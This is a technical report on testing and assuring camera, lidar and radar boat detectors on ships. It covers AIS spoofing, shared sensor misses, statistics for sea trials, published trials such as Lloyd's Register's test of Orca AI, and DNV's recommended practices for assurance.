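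Some filters can remove objects that a lookout needs to see. *Visual Lidar Recursive Online Tracker (ViLiROT) for Autonomous Surface Vessels* uses lidar for position and camera images to match detections to tracks. It suppresses false lidar tracks by discarding objects that do not move in the video. This may suit a harbour full of piers, but it could also discard a drifting log or a resting kayaker. A ship that uses such a filter needs to be tested with stationary targets.

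### Charts and boats close to land

A chart lets the software ignore echoes from land, piers and buoys, which would otherwise fill the track list. Dalhaug and colleagues ran the same lidar tracker on one harbour recording with different maps. The correct number of tracks was six. The tracker produced 33 without a map. With only a chart-type outline from OpenStreetMap, it still produced 22, because the outline lacked some structures.

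They then widened the land mask by adding a two-metre margin to their own precise map. This removed the land but also some boats completely, and the tracker detected the kayak only after it had moved well away from the dock. Two metres is less than the positioning error of most ships, and a one-degree heading error alone requires a margin of 32 metres at one mile. A kayaker following the shore at that range could stay inside the mask throughout the encounter.

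Combining the mask with a camera adds another risk. If the camera overestimates the distance by 57 metres, a boat 40 metres off a quay appears to be on land, and the software deletes it. The developer can reduce this risk by having the software delete a detection only if the whole range of possible positions lies on land.

A buoy swings on its mooring, so its mask has to cover a circle, and an angler's boat tied to the buoy lies inside that circle. The software can expect one object there instead of ignoring the area. If the radar echo splits in two or a second box appears in the camera image, something is beside the buoy. Radar merges close targets, and *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019) found that cameras help to separate them.

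### Missing and false AIS positions

AIS gives a ship's identity, course and speed at ranges where the ship fills only a few pixels of a camera image, but it covers only ships that transmit truthfully. Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz has exposed this limit since February 2026. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that monitors shipping in the region, warns that its AIS-based map of the strait does not capture ships that pass without transmitting. In late September, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for the region, reported that independent tracking data showed fewer than ten transits a day in each direction, while US naval data showed about 30 in total, a difference of roughly 12 or more. The centre does not explain the difference, but ships sailing with AIS switched off are a likely cause.

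The other kinds of AIS failure have also become more common there. The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* reported a rise in both silent transits and spoofing (broadcasting false data). *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported in November that jamming was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. The level of interference varies, and UKMTO found in August that reports of satellite interference were below their March peak.

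These rates do not apply to ordinary waters, but false positions also occur outside the Gulf. MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) describes a Chinese research vessel that held station between Taiwan and the Philippines for days while its AIS reported it elsewhere. A nearby ship relying on AIS alone would not have detected it.

A few rules limit the damage from missing or false AIS reports. The absence of an AIS report should never count against a track, because most small boats send none. When a report and a radar echo fall within the same gate, the software can attach the reported identity to the track. When the radar should see the reported ship but does not, the display should keep the report but mark it as unconfirmed. The check that counts AIS ships the cameras have missed should include only ships confirmed by radar. Otherwise, a few spoofed ships would make a working detector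 look as if it had failed.

The pattern of errors also helps to locate the fault. If another ship's AIS position disagrees with its radar echo, that ship's report is probably wrong. If every AIS position and the whole charted coastline are displaced from the radar picture by the same amount, the observing ship's own position is wrong. The second case is more dangerous because the land mask moves too and may cover open water with boats on it. The software should then switch the mask off and accept the extra tracks.

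A second source of position helps near land. Brekke and colleagues disconnected the satellite positioning of the ferry milliAmpere halfway through a 1,060-metre trip, then located it with lidar and motion sensors. The average error in the second half was 2.3 metres. The method needs fixed structures within lidar range, so it would not work on the open sea, and its error is still larger than the margin that hid boats in the harbour recording.

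Published tests of AIS fusion provide little evidence about how it handles false data. Hem, Brekke and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar*, fed radar and AIS tracks to a collision-avoidance system on a six-metre boat, which behaved safely and followed the rules in encounters with two target vessels. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) presents a single tracker that accounts for wrongly received identities. On real data, the tracker's average error score was 2,353 metres, against 2,042 for a simpler sequential method (lower is better). This comparison is inconclusive because true positions were available only for ships that sent AIS reports. Any trial that treats AIS as the truth has the same weakness and cannot measure performance on boats missing from AIS.

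From 1 January 2028, ships may carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of AIS. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) lists the components of VDES as AIS, application-specific messages, a data link between ships and shore, and a satellite link. DNV describes the exchange as secure and reliable, so messages may be harder to forge. But VDES is voluntary, and small craft without AIS will probably not carry it either. A transmitter connected to a jammed or spoofed satellite receiver will also still send a wrong position.

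### Misses that sensors share

If a radar misses 30% of small boats and a camera misses 20%, a simple calculation gives a joint miss rate of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. This is valid only if a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other no more likely. In a hypothetical trial with 200 encounters, a developer can check this by counting the boats that both sensors missed:

| Conditions | Encounters | Radar missed | Camera missed | Both missed | Both missed, if independent |
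|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough sea | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Other | 180 | 42 | 24 | 6 | 5.6 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 12 |

The radar and camera have a joint miss rate of 10%, rather than the 6% expected if their misses were independent across all encounters. Their misses are independent within each kind of sea, but both sensors do badly in the same tenth of the encounters, where the radar misses 90% of the boats and the camera misses 80%. A system that required both sensors to detect a boat would miss 40% of the boats overall.

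Shared misses matter more as the sensors improve. If two sensors each miss 5% of targets and their misses are independent, both miss the same target 0.25% of the time. If the same sensors are blind together 2% of the time and their misses are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is about 2.1%, about eight times as high. Improving the sensors in other conditions cannot bring that rate below 2%.

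IMO's MASS Code addresses this directly. Paragraph 7.9 asks that measures to reduce risk take account of foreseeable events that may affect several systems at the same time. The measures should consist mainly of independent layers, in proportion to the risk, and include predefined fallback states. Several such events are easy to foresee on any ship:

| Event | What it affects | What may still work |
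|---|---|---|
| Rough sea | Radar, cameras and lidar | AIS, for vessels that carry it |
| Heavy rain | Short-wavelength radar, cameras and lidar | Long-wavelength radar, AIS |
| Satellite jamming or spoofing | AIS, chart position and land mask | Radar and cameras, with the mask off |
| Heading sensor fault | Matching between all sensors, and the land mask | Each sensor's own picture |
| Cargo or a mast blocking the view | Every sensor mounted in the same place | A sensor at the bow |
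| Power or network failure | Everything on that supply | A separately powered radar, a human lookout |

Paragraph 9.6 calls for redundant sub-systems that keep a function working after component failures, "including systemic or systematic failures". The Code defines a systematic failure as the result of inadequate work processes, and a training set without kayaks fits that definition. A second computer running the same network would not protect against that failure. A systemic failure comes from flaws in the system's structure, such as unforeseen interactions between its parts. For example, a spoofed position can move the land mask over a real boat even though the radar, the chart and the tracker may all be working as designed.

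In the hypothetical trial, the developer can exclude rough seas from the conditions in which the cameras and radar replace a lookout. The joint miss rate in the other encounters is 6 in 180, or about 3%. The ship then needs another safeguard in rough seas, such as an officer on the bridge and a lower speed.

Excluding difficult conditions doesn't help when both sensors miss a target because of the target itself. A low, dark kayak without a reflector can be hard for both to detect even in a flat calm, so limits on waves or visibility won't solve the problem. Sorting the joint misses by type of target as well as by weather would reveal this. The developer then has to add a sensor that detects kayaks better, limit the ship's speed where people paddle, or leave kayaks to a human lookout.

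## Testing the detector and judging the results

Before a flag state accepts a detector, alone or combined with radar, it needs to know how often the system will report a boat too late and how often it will report one that is not there. A benchmark score gives neither rate. In *Electronic Outlook*, a study for the Danish Maritime Authority, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find ships and buoys in pictures taken from ferries. Its mean average precision was 62.7%. It found all 130 nearby ships and buoys in the test images, but only about a third of the distant buoys and two-thirds of the distant ships. Across 111 images, it also marked 40 objects that were not there. The team separated near from far by eye, so the results do not give detection ranges in miles.

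The overlap rule behind average precision can also favour the wrong boxes. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) argues that the usual overlap measures are unsuitable at sea because distance is estimated from the bottom edge of the vessel. For a yacht 20 pixels high, one nautical mile from a camera mounted 15 metres above the water with 70 pixels per degree, a box around the lower 45% of the yacht has the right waterline but fails the 0.5 overlap test. A full-size box three pixels too high passes with an overlap of 0.74 but places the yacht nearly 200 metres too far away.

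### Measuring encounters

The flag state can base its decision on the miss rate per encounter, with a required range of 2.5 nautical miles, and the number of false alarms per hour. Both measures are in the example requirement for ten-metre boats. A false object counts as one false alarm, however many frames it lasts. A third measure, the range at first steady detection, is the range from which the system keeps reporting the target until it passes. The tester decides beforehand how long a gap in reporting to allow, for example while a wave hides the boat.

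Suppose a boat appears on the display at 3.4 miles, vanishes at 3.2 and returns for good at 2.3. The system passes if the tester counts the first appearance, but the officer had no usable report until 2.3 miles. The tester should therefore apply the requirement to the range from which the boat stays on the display, and count this encounter as a miss. Dalhaug and colleagues judged their harbour maps in a similar way, mainly by the number of false tracks and the time at which each track began.

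Results also have to stay separate for each condition. In this hypothetical trial, the requirement allows a 1% miss rate and one false alarm in four hours:

| Condition | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | Median steady range (nautical miles) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full day | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 4.1 | 1 in 40 hours |
| Low sun | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 2.9 | 9 in 20 hours |
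| Both | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 3.7 | 10 in 60 hours |

The system raised a false alarm nearly every two hours in low sun, although the average across both conditions was one every six hours, which appears to meet the limit. The median range looks comfortable in both conditions, but it does not reflect the few boats that the system reported late. The system missed no boats in full daylight, but 150 encounters are too few to support a 1% miss rate.

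### How many encounters a claim needs

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and any higher miss rate would make a result with no misses even less likely. This bound is approximately 3/n. The table lists how many encounters without a miss are needed to put the upper bound below each miss rate.

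| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer should choose a column before the trial begins. Planning for no misses gives the shortest trial, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would get through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. Adding encounters after each bad result until the total looks acceptable is unfair, because each extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck.

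The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, with hours in place of encounters. To support a limit of one false alarm in four hours, the system must run for 12 hours with no false alarms, 19 hours with one, or about 25 hours with two. Those hours should come from different days, since a flock of gulls can cause a dozen alarms in one afternoon.

The formula applies only if encounters are independent, and all the frames of one approach count as a single encounter. Repeated runs with the same boat are only partly independent, because a detector that misses a grey dinghy once will probably miss it again. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per boat and r is the correlation between results for the same boat. With ten boats, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs count as about 31 independent runs. A trial without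 a miss would then support a miss rate under 10% instead of under 1%. Testing ten more boats would improve the evidence far more than another 30 runs with each of the original ten.

### Needing fewer encounters

The full coverage grid had 2,560 cells. Filling it with 59 encounters per cell, which is only enough to support a claim of "under 5%", would take about 151,000 encounters, or 151 years for a ship that meets 1,000 targets a year. Each approaching target passes through all four range bands, which cuts the number of encounters to 37,760, but that is still impractical.

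Narrowing the operating limits reduces testing the most. The example requirement left 96 cells, or 24 kinds of approach, which need 1,416 runs at 59 runs each. At 20 staged runs a day, that is 71 days at sea. The reduction is valid only if the system can detect when it has left those limits and the crew then acts.

Requiring zero misses in every cell is unrealistic. A detector that misses 1% of boats has a 55% chance of detecting all 59 in one cell, and almost no chance of doing so in all 24 cells. A detector whose true miss rate is at the 5% limit in every cell would still pass about one of the 24 by chance. The test plan therefore has to allow some misses and specify in advance what happens when one cell fails.

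Merging cells assumes that the detector performs equally well in all of them. If the developer spreads 60 encounters evenly over four merged cells, each gets 15. A cell with a true miss rate of 10% would then show no misses 21% of the time.

A developer could run all 299 encounters with the smallest boat, seen from the bow, in one-metre waves at 400 lux, and claim the result for the other cells too. This assumes that the other cells are easier. The assumption is sensible for causes such as distance and haze, where physics gives the order of difficulty, but less safe for a learned detector's own weaknesses. Glare is worst in bright light, not at the 400-lux limit, and some networks lose more accuracy on large ships than on small ones when used in new waters. A few dozen encounters spread over the supposedly easy cells can show that the assumption is wrong but cannot prove it right.

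Earlier evidence can replace part of a trial if it comes from the same version of the detector, a similar camera height and similar waters. If the flag state agrees to count each old encounter as half a new one, 200 old encounters without a miss leave 199 to run instead of 299. The discount is a judgement, so the two sides should agree on it before the new results arrive. Simulated encounters can also count at a discount, within the limits that paired real recordings support.

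The developer can also use the measured ranges instead of pass-or-fail results. If steady ranges follow a bell curve, 60 encounters, a fifth of the usual number, are enough to support a 1% miss rate, provided the average lies about 2.8 standard deviations beyond the required range. A kayak that the network does not recognise at any distance does not fit the curve, so this method suits familiar boats better than rare ones.

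### A sea trial with known targets

A sea trial needs targets whose positions the tester knows at every moment. Testers usually hire boats, fit each with a satellite receiver and log its position every second. A boat starts each run about five miles away, beyond the cameras' detection range, and steers to pass 200 metres clear of the ship. At 2.5 miles, that offset is only 2.5 degrees, so the view is almost the same as on a collision course. At a closing speed of 25 knots, each run takes 12 minutes plus the return to the start, which allows about three runs an hour.

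The plan should mix the order of boats and directions so that the kayaks do not all arrive in the evening light. Operators should not know when the next target is due. A manikin with its own receiver should take the place of a swimmer. To a thermal camera, a dry plastic head at air temperature is a poor substitute for wet skin, so the tester should first compare the manikin with a volunteer in safe water near the ship. A wave buoy and a light sensor record the conditions of each run. The tester counts false alarms in separate hours without staged targets, as in the trial with unfamiliar objects.

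The record of true positions also contains errors. In the Trondheim Fjord radar trial, *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* estimates each boat's position between reports by drawing a straight line from one report to the next. If a boat at 10 knots makes a 90-degree turn in the ten seconds between two reports, the line passes about ten metres from its real path. This error matters little at two miles, but it can spoil a measurement of close-range accuracy. The trial also assumed that the record included every vessel present. If an unrecorded boat enters the area, detecting it counts as a false alarm and missing it goes unnoticed. A drone overhead or observers on shore can log such boats.

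Using AIS as the source of truth makes a detector look better than it is, although AIS is free and works on every voyage. Suppose 100 vessels pass, 60 of them with AIS. The detector misses one of the 60, most of which are large, and 12 of the 40 small craft without AIS. Its miss rate is 1.7% when judged against AIS, but 13% across all 100 vessels.

### A sealed test set and repeat runs

The trial recordings can be used to test later versions, provided that the maker cannot train on them. An independent test house can keep the recordings and accept each version as a finished file with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then returns the number of misses and false alarms in each cell, but not the images. The maker can still learn a little from each set of totals, for example by submitting 30 versions and keeping whichever scores best. The test house should therefore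 log every submission and regularly replace some of the recordings with new ones.

Replaying old recordings is enough when only the network's weights have changed. A new lens, camera or mounting height changes the images the detector receives, so the old recordings no longer represent them and the maker has to test at sea again.

When two versions run on the same recordings, the comparison depends on the encounters where their results differ. In the earlier example, the old version missed 50 of 1,000 encounters and the new one missed 40, because it fixed 35 of the old misses but added 25 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The test would therefore not establish that the new version is better, and someone should review the 25 new misses before anyone installs it. If most of them are kayaks, the lower total does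 not justify the update.

### Lloyd's Register's trial of Orca AI

The best-documented independent trial of a commercial system took place on a small container ship in the Mediterranean. Marine Link's *Lloyd’s Register Live Trials Orca AI's Navigation Technology Onboard Vessel* (April 2026) reports that Lloyd's Register put its own assessor on board. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles in five days, from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta via Montenegro. According to Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea*, the assessors recorded the system's display, the radar and chart screens, and what people could see from the bridge every 30 minutes in open sea and every five minutes in congested water. They made 98 observations of 739 relevant targets, by day, at night, and at sunrise and sunset.

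Orca AI reports a precision of 94%, a recall of 98.6% and no downtime. One case from the voyage is more persuasive than these averages. At night, the system's thermal camera gave the officer of the watch the first sign of a small, unlit wooden boat that had drifted from its mooring. The officer altered course and reported the boat to the local authorities.

The published counts are inconsistent. Workboat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems* explains the 94% as 635 correct detections out of 739 targets, but 635 out of 739 is 86%. If the 635 and both published percentages are right, there were about 644 real targets, of which the detector missed nine, and 41 false detections. These add up to 685, which leaves 54 of the 739 unexplained.

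The comparison also favoured the system because the list of true targets came partly from Orca AI's own screen and recordings. A boat that only the system detected could go on the list, but a boat it missed was listed only if radar, AIS or a person detected it. Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 boats and the other sources find six of the ten it missed. The list then holds 96 boats, and the measured recall is 94% instead of 90%.

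One encounter can account for several of the 739 targets. A ship in view for 20 minutes in congested water appears in four observations, and an anchored one may appear in more. Ten misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 2.3% if the targets were all separate encounters, but at about 4% if each ship appeared four times on average.

The public accounts don't break down results by range, target size or light level, so a boat first detected at 300 metres counts as much as one detected at three miles. They also omit the number of false alarms per hour, which can't be calculated from the precision figure alone. The system showed about 41 false objects across 98 observations, an average of 0.4 at a time. If each lasted a minute, the system raised about 25 an hour, and if each lasted ten minutes, about 2.5. Orca AI offers the full evaluation on request, and that is the first place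 for a shipowner to look for these figures. As it stands, the trial is fair evidence that the system helps a crew that keeps its own lookout, but it does not support replacing the lookout with the system.

### Japan's MEGURI2040 ships

Japan has tested perception systems on more ships than any single trial elsewhere, through MEGURI2040, the Nippon Foundation's programme for crewless ships. In the first stage, a container ship sailed about 140 miles and a ferry about 400 miles, both under automatic control from berth to berth. Furuno, which built the perception unit, describes how the unit combined radar, AIS and cameras in *無人運航船用のAR（拡張現実）を用いた情報表示システムの開発(2年目)* (2022). The cameras detected another ferry at nine nautical miles but did not at first recognise the type of ship. A large ferry that also appears on radar and AIS is among the easiest targets to detect, and the report gives no miss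 rate or false-alarm rate.

*AI画像認識を利用した物標検出センサと船上センサのセンサフュージョンに関する技術開発* (2024), from 日本舶用工業会, Japan's association of ship-equipment makers, describes a more demanding goal. Japan Radio set out to detect a boat ten metres long and two metres high from more than 3.4 nautical miles, the maximum range at which the radar standard requires detection. The bearing had to be right to within one degree and the distance to within 1%, or 30 metres for close targets. The company tested the system on a cargo ship, the *Daini Hokuren Maru*, which later joined MEGURI2040.

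Fixed cameras watch a wide arc, and a zoom camera that can narrow its view to 2.3 degrees examines doubtful objects. At full zoom, the boat at 3.4 miles would be about 15 pixels high. The software points the zoom camera first at objects that have no AIS or radar track and that the fixed cameras detect with low confidence. This is a good use of a single zoom camera, but it never examines a kayak that neither the radar nor the fixed cameras detect. A trial should therefore score the whole detection process, not just the zoom camera's pictures.

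MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison by Japan's transport ministry, lists radar and AIS on all four ships in the second stage. The new flagship and the *Daini Hokuren Maru* have cameras covering 360 degrees, a smaller container ship has cameras covering 180 degrees, and a ferry to an outlying island relies on people instead of cameras. On every ship, the crew still identify other vessels' lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals. The programme's results therefore concern ships on which machines do part of the lookout.

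Published figures tend to describe a system's activity rather than its accuracy. MLIT reports that an image-recognition system from Furuno and its partners captured more than 12,500 targets on a working ship, where the crew evaluated it. The total gives no miss rate without the number of targets the system failed to detect. 日本船舶技術研究協会's *MEGURI2040に係る安全性評価* (2025), a summary of the programme's safety evaluation, aims for safety at least equal to that of humans. It concentrates on route-planning software and on handling emergencies, such as a fire, with fewer crew, and gives no detection statistics. ClassNK has also published none for its qualification of the flagship's perception system.

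The ministry's draft inspection procedure could produce the missing numbers. Under MLIT's *自動運航システム等の検査の方法（案）*, inspectors check the design, the equipment before installation and the system on board. The ship may then sail with the system running while the crew do every task the system will eventually take over. The ship receives a certificate as an autonomous vessel only after a further inspection in operation. A ship that meets 1,000 targets a year would collect 299 encounters in less than four months at almost no extra cost. Most would be with large ships in ordinary weather, so the owner would still have to stage encounters with small boats. Someone would also have to search the recordings for boats that both the crew and the system missed.

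### How well human lookouts do

The MASS Code's benchmark is the safety of a conventional ship, but there are few measurements of how well people keep a lookout. Blanke and colleagues made some in the summer of 2018 on ferries in Danish waters. A navigator wore eye-tracking glasses while cameras at the front of the ferry filmed the same scene. The team compared the moment when the navigator's eyes first fixed on an object for at least a tenth of a second with the moment when the network first detected and classified that object in the recordings.

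The network was on average 24 seconds earlier than the navigator, 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys. The standard deviation was 41 seconds, so if the differences are normally distributed, the navigator was first about 28% of the time. A ship at 15 knots travels 185 metres in 24 seconds, which is a useful margin in a narrow channel but a small one in open water.

The study provides limited evidence about replacing a lookout. It could compare detection times only for objects that both the navigator and the network found, so the comparison leaves out objects that either missed, as well as the network's false detections. The glasses worked only in daylight and could not show which radar or chart symbols the navigator was looking at. A fixation does not prove that the navigator recognised a hazard, and a late fixation may be sensible when there is nearer traffic to watch. The navigator of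 one ferry kept checking a headland because experience suggested that a fast ship might come out from behind it. Blanke and colleagues did not study how navigators interpreted what they saw.

The cameras also had a short range. The network detected objects reliably once they covered about 400 to 500 pixels. With these lenses, a boat ten metres long and two metres high would cover that many pixels at a distance of 600 metres at most, while the example requirement is 2.5 nautical miles.

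A comparison between a detector and a human lookout depends on how alert the lookout is. Häkkinen, Törmä and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Scanning Strategies of Maritime Pilots During Navigation*, recorded the eye movements of pilots in a simulator and found that they looked outside more than anywhere else. Those pilots were advising a master who was steering through a confined archipelago, so they could be expected to be alert. In a report quoted by Marine Link, UK accident investigators wrote that humans "do not make good monitors" and find other things to do when they have too little stimulation. A lookout in the fourth hour of a quiet night watch may miss boats that the same person would spot in a trial.

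A fair comparison would put the lookout and the system on the same ship for the same encounters and judge both at the same range. The lookout should have binoculars, radar and the usual other duties, and should not know when targets will appear. Several lookouts should take part, by day and at night, and both early and late in the watch. The tester should count misses and false reports for both the lookouts and the system. Having lookouts press a button when they see a boat gives a clear detection time, though it may also make them more attentive than usual.

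If a person and a system each miss 4% of boats and their misses are unrelated, such a trial needs about 1,200 encounters to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is no more than two percentage points worse. For an alerting aid, it matters more whether the officer does better with the display than without it. A tester can measure this by switching the display on for randomly chosen watches and comparing how far away the officer reports each boat.

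### Collisions despite a camera

No official investigation appears to have traced a merchant ship's collision to a miss by a learned detector. The best-known cases come from ocean racing, where solo sailors have to sleep while their boats are under way.

In January 2021, Boris Herrmann's yacht *Seaexplorer* struck a Spanish fishing vessel in the Bay of Biscay, about 100 miles from the finish of the Vendée Globe, a solo race round the world. The yacht was making about 17 knots, and the 29-metre fishing vessel was hauling in its catch at one or two knots. According to Rieker's *Vendée Globe* (2021), Herrmann was asleep and remembered no alarm. The yacht carried radar, an AIS receiver and OSCAR, a system that scans the sea with video and thermal cameras. Herrmann thought OSCAR's optics had clouded over. The night was misty, but the radar had worked during a dozen or so earlier encounters, and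 the fishing captain insisted his AIS was on. Rieker considers it most plausible that alarms did sound and the exhausted skipper noticed them too late.

If so, the camera's failure was only part of the cause. To wake a sleeping skipper five minutes before impact at that speed, the system would have had to report the vessel at about 1.5 nautical miles, in mist. According to YACHT's *"Initiatives-Cœur" rams UFO and turns northwards*, Herrmann had also linked OSCAR to the autopilot so that it could steer clear in an emergency without him. If the camera was no longer working reliably, he had lost that safeguard too, and the radar and AIS alarms could help only if they woke an exhausted sailor. A test of detection alone would not have revealed this dependence on the camera and on the skipper waking.

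Eighteen boats in that race carried OSCAR, according to Marine Industry News' *Is maritime pollution the overall winner of the Vendée Globe?*. The magazine YACHT named four boats that had hit unidentified objects and noted that many of the leading teams carried the system. The company's marketing head said it detects only what sticks out of the water and that there would never be a remedy for the race's most severe weather. These reports do not show how often the system missed objects, because nobody counted the ones it helped crews avoid.

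Better detection would not have prevented every collision between ships and small craft. In April 2024, the 274-metre tanker *Apache* and the ten-metre trawler *Serinah* collided off the west coast of Scotland in good visibility. According to the *Safety flyer to the fishing industry*, published by the British government, the trawler was visible on the tanker's radar, but the watchkeepers on both vessels did not appreciate the risk in time. The tanker's crew were used to small fishing boats moving clear at the last minute. This encounter would count as a success in a detection trial because the trawler was visible on radar.

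Sun glare can blind both people and cameras. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, describes an incident involving a crew transfer vessel and an uncrewed vessel in glare. It concluded that keeping watch by eye was not enough and questioned whether the crew had also been using radar and AIS effectively.

To establish whether a detector failed in such a case, investigators would need the raw video, the detector's boxes and scores, the alerts and the crew's responses, all with synchronized timestamps. An alert log alone would not be enough, because it would look the same whether the camera did not capture the boat, the network did not detect it or the threshold filtered out the detection.

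## Building the assurance case with DNV's recommended practices

After its trials, a developer has pixel measurements, sealed test results, replays and logs. A flag state cannot judge from any one of these whether the ship will find the boats it needs to find. An assurance case connects them in a structured argument that starts from a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and records the assumptions. DNV has published several documents that help with this work, and their similar titles make them easy to confuse.

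### Which document covers what

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, covers any system that contains an AI component. It describes how to write requirements for a particular system and how to show, throughout the system's life, that it meets them. It does not cover the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved. DNV-RP-0665, on machine-learning applications, partly fills this gap by also covering the organisation that builds the model.

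DNV-RP-0510, the oldest of the three, began as a framework for assessing machine-learning projects. DNV later announced an update for early 2024 that would cover data-driven applications in general, particularly classical AI. The update has probably come out, because *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, lists the document as *Assurance of data driven applications*.

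| Document | Edition | Subject | Use for a ship's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0671 | September 2023 | Systems that contain AI | The whole perception system and the people who use it |
| DNV-RP-0665 | October 2023 | Machine-learning applications | The network and the team that trains it |
| DNV-RP-0510 | Update announced for early 2024 | Data-driven applications | Statistical parts, such as detection rates that a tracker takes from recordings |
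| DNV-CG-0264 | September 2021, first issued in 2018 | Autonomous and remotely operated ships | Approval of the ship's concept and its new technology |
| AROS notations | January 2025 | The same ships, as an addition to their class certificate | A label for what the ship's system does and who controls it |

According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, RP-0671 cites RP-0665 and RP-0510. RP-0665 also cites RP-0510, along with DNV's documents on data quality, sensor systems and digital twins. A developer can therefore start with RP-0671 and use the others where a claim depends on a model, a camera or a data set.

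The guideline and the notations apply to the ship. DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), guideline DNV-CG-0264, covers four operating concepts. In one, the "decision supported navigational watch", technology supports an officer on board and may cover tasks the crew normally do, such as lookout. The guideline builds on an IMO circular on approving alternatives to existing rules, and DNV uses it, in agreement with flag states, for third-party checks of projects. Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* reported that a newer edition was open for comment, along with the AROS notations.

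DNV sorts its AROS (Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships) notations by function, degree of autonomy, and whether control is on board, ashore or both. A camera system that alerts the officer would come under navigation, decision support and control on board. Flag and coastal states still make the final decision. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the notations combine functional requirements with the guideline's risk-based process and are deliberately not prescriptive.

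That process has two parts. System qualification checks a single technology, and concept qualification checks a vessel's design and how its owner plans to operate it. Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV see an advantage in being able to reuse qualified technology on later ships. A learned detector, however, can be reused safely only at the camera heights and in the waters and light in which it was tested.

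### How RP-0671 builds an argument

DNV provides its recommended practices to people with an account and a subscription on its Veracity platform. Its public summaries, slides and course outline describe the main steps.

The process starts by identifying the people the system affects. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, which summarises the document's introduction, counts bystanders among them, as well as users and operators. The next step is to model the whole system, because a component's accuracy matters only through its effect on everything connected to it. The model must also describe the component's agency, meaning its authority, its autonomy and the human oversight it is under. DNV does not assume that more oversight always lowers the risk, since a component may do some tasks better or faster than a person.

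*Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a set of DNV slides, quotes an ISO standard's definition of assurance: "Grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The argument starts from a top claim. A strategy divides this claim into smaller ones, and a rationale explains why the smaller ones are enough. Each branch ends in evidence, which can be a fact or an assumption.

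Two claims can have the same probability but very different support. A developer may estimate a 5% miss rate from 124 sea trials or from an engineer's intuition. RP-0671 calls this difference knowledge strength, and also gives guidance on a probabilistic model for working out how doubts about a component affect claims about the system. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) cites a method, by Hafver and others, that uses three-valued logic to carry knowledge strength up through an argument. In the usual form of such a logic, a statement can be true, false or undetermined, and one undetermined premise leaves the conclusion undetermined even when all the others are true.

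Several organisations build a ship's perception system, and none of them can support every claim about it. Each therefore produces an assurance module for its own part, and contracts keep the modules consistent. Each party must claim and support what another requires of it, and if the claims and requirements do not match, the parties negotiate a trade-off. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, take the idea from contract-based design, in which a contract pairs each guarantee with the assumptions under which it holds. They cite earlier work that both contributed to on the modular assurance of an autonomous ferry.

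Finally, the parties repeat the process when the system or its surroundings change. DNV (2023) recommends assuring the system continuously, or at least every time it changes.

### RP-0665 across a model's life

DNV's *AI training course* gives the fullest public outline of RP-0665. Users first determine the complexity level of a high-risk application and which requirements apply to it. Some requirements concern the organisation, such as its maturity and how it manages data, risks and decisions. Others concern the project's planning, control, information and quality management. The rest cover the model's features and the stages of its life cycle.

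DNV describes a life cycle that runs from problem definition through data acquisition and model development to deployment and update, often several times over. For a boat detector, problem definition means specifying the target, range and conditions before training a network. Data acquisition means filling the coverage grid with images from the right camera at the right height. During development, the team has to log every version it tries and keep the sealed recordings out of training. At deployment, the team should check that the ship's computer produces the same bounding boxes as the development computer, since software that shrinks or compresses frames differently can erase a distant boat. The team then needs to compare each update with the old version, encounter by encounter.

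The features are performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness and human oversight. Fairness matters because a detector that finds white yachts but misses dark wooden fishing boats puts the people on the fishing boats at greater risk. Privacy matters in harbours, where the cameras also film people on quays and other boats.

### One claim from top to bottom

A hypothetical owner of a coastal cargo ship claims that the ship detects an unlit 6 m boat at one nautical mile, at night, up to sea state 3 (waves of up to 1.25 metres). The claim omits how fast the ship and boat are moving and how often the system may fail.

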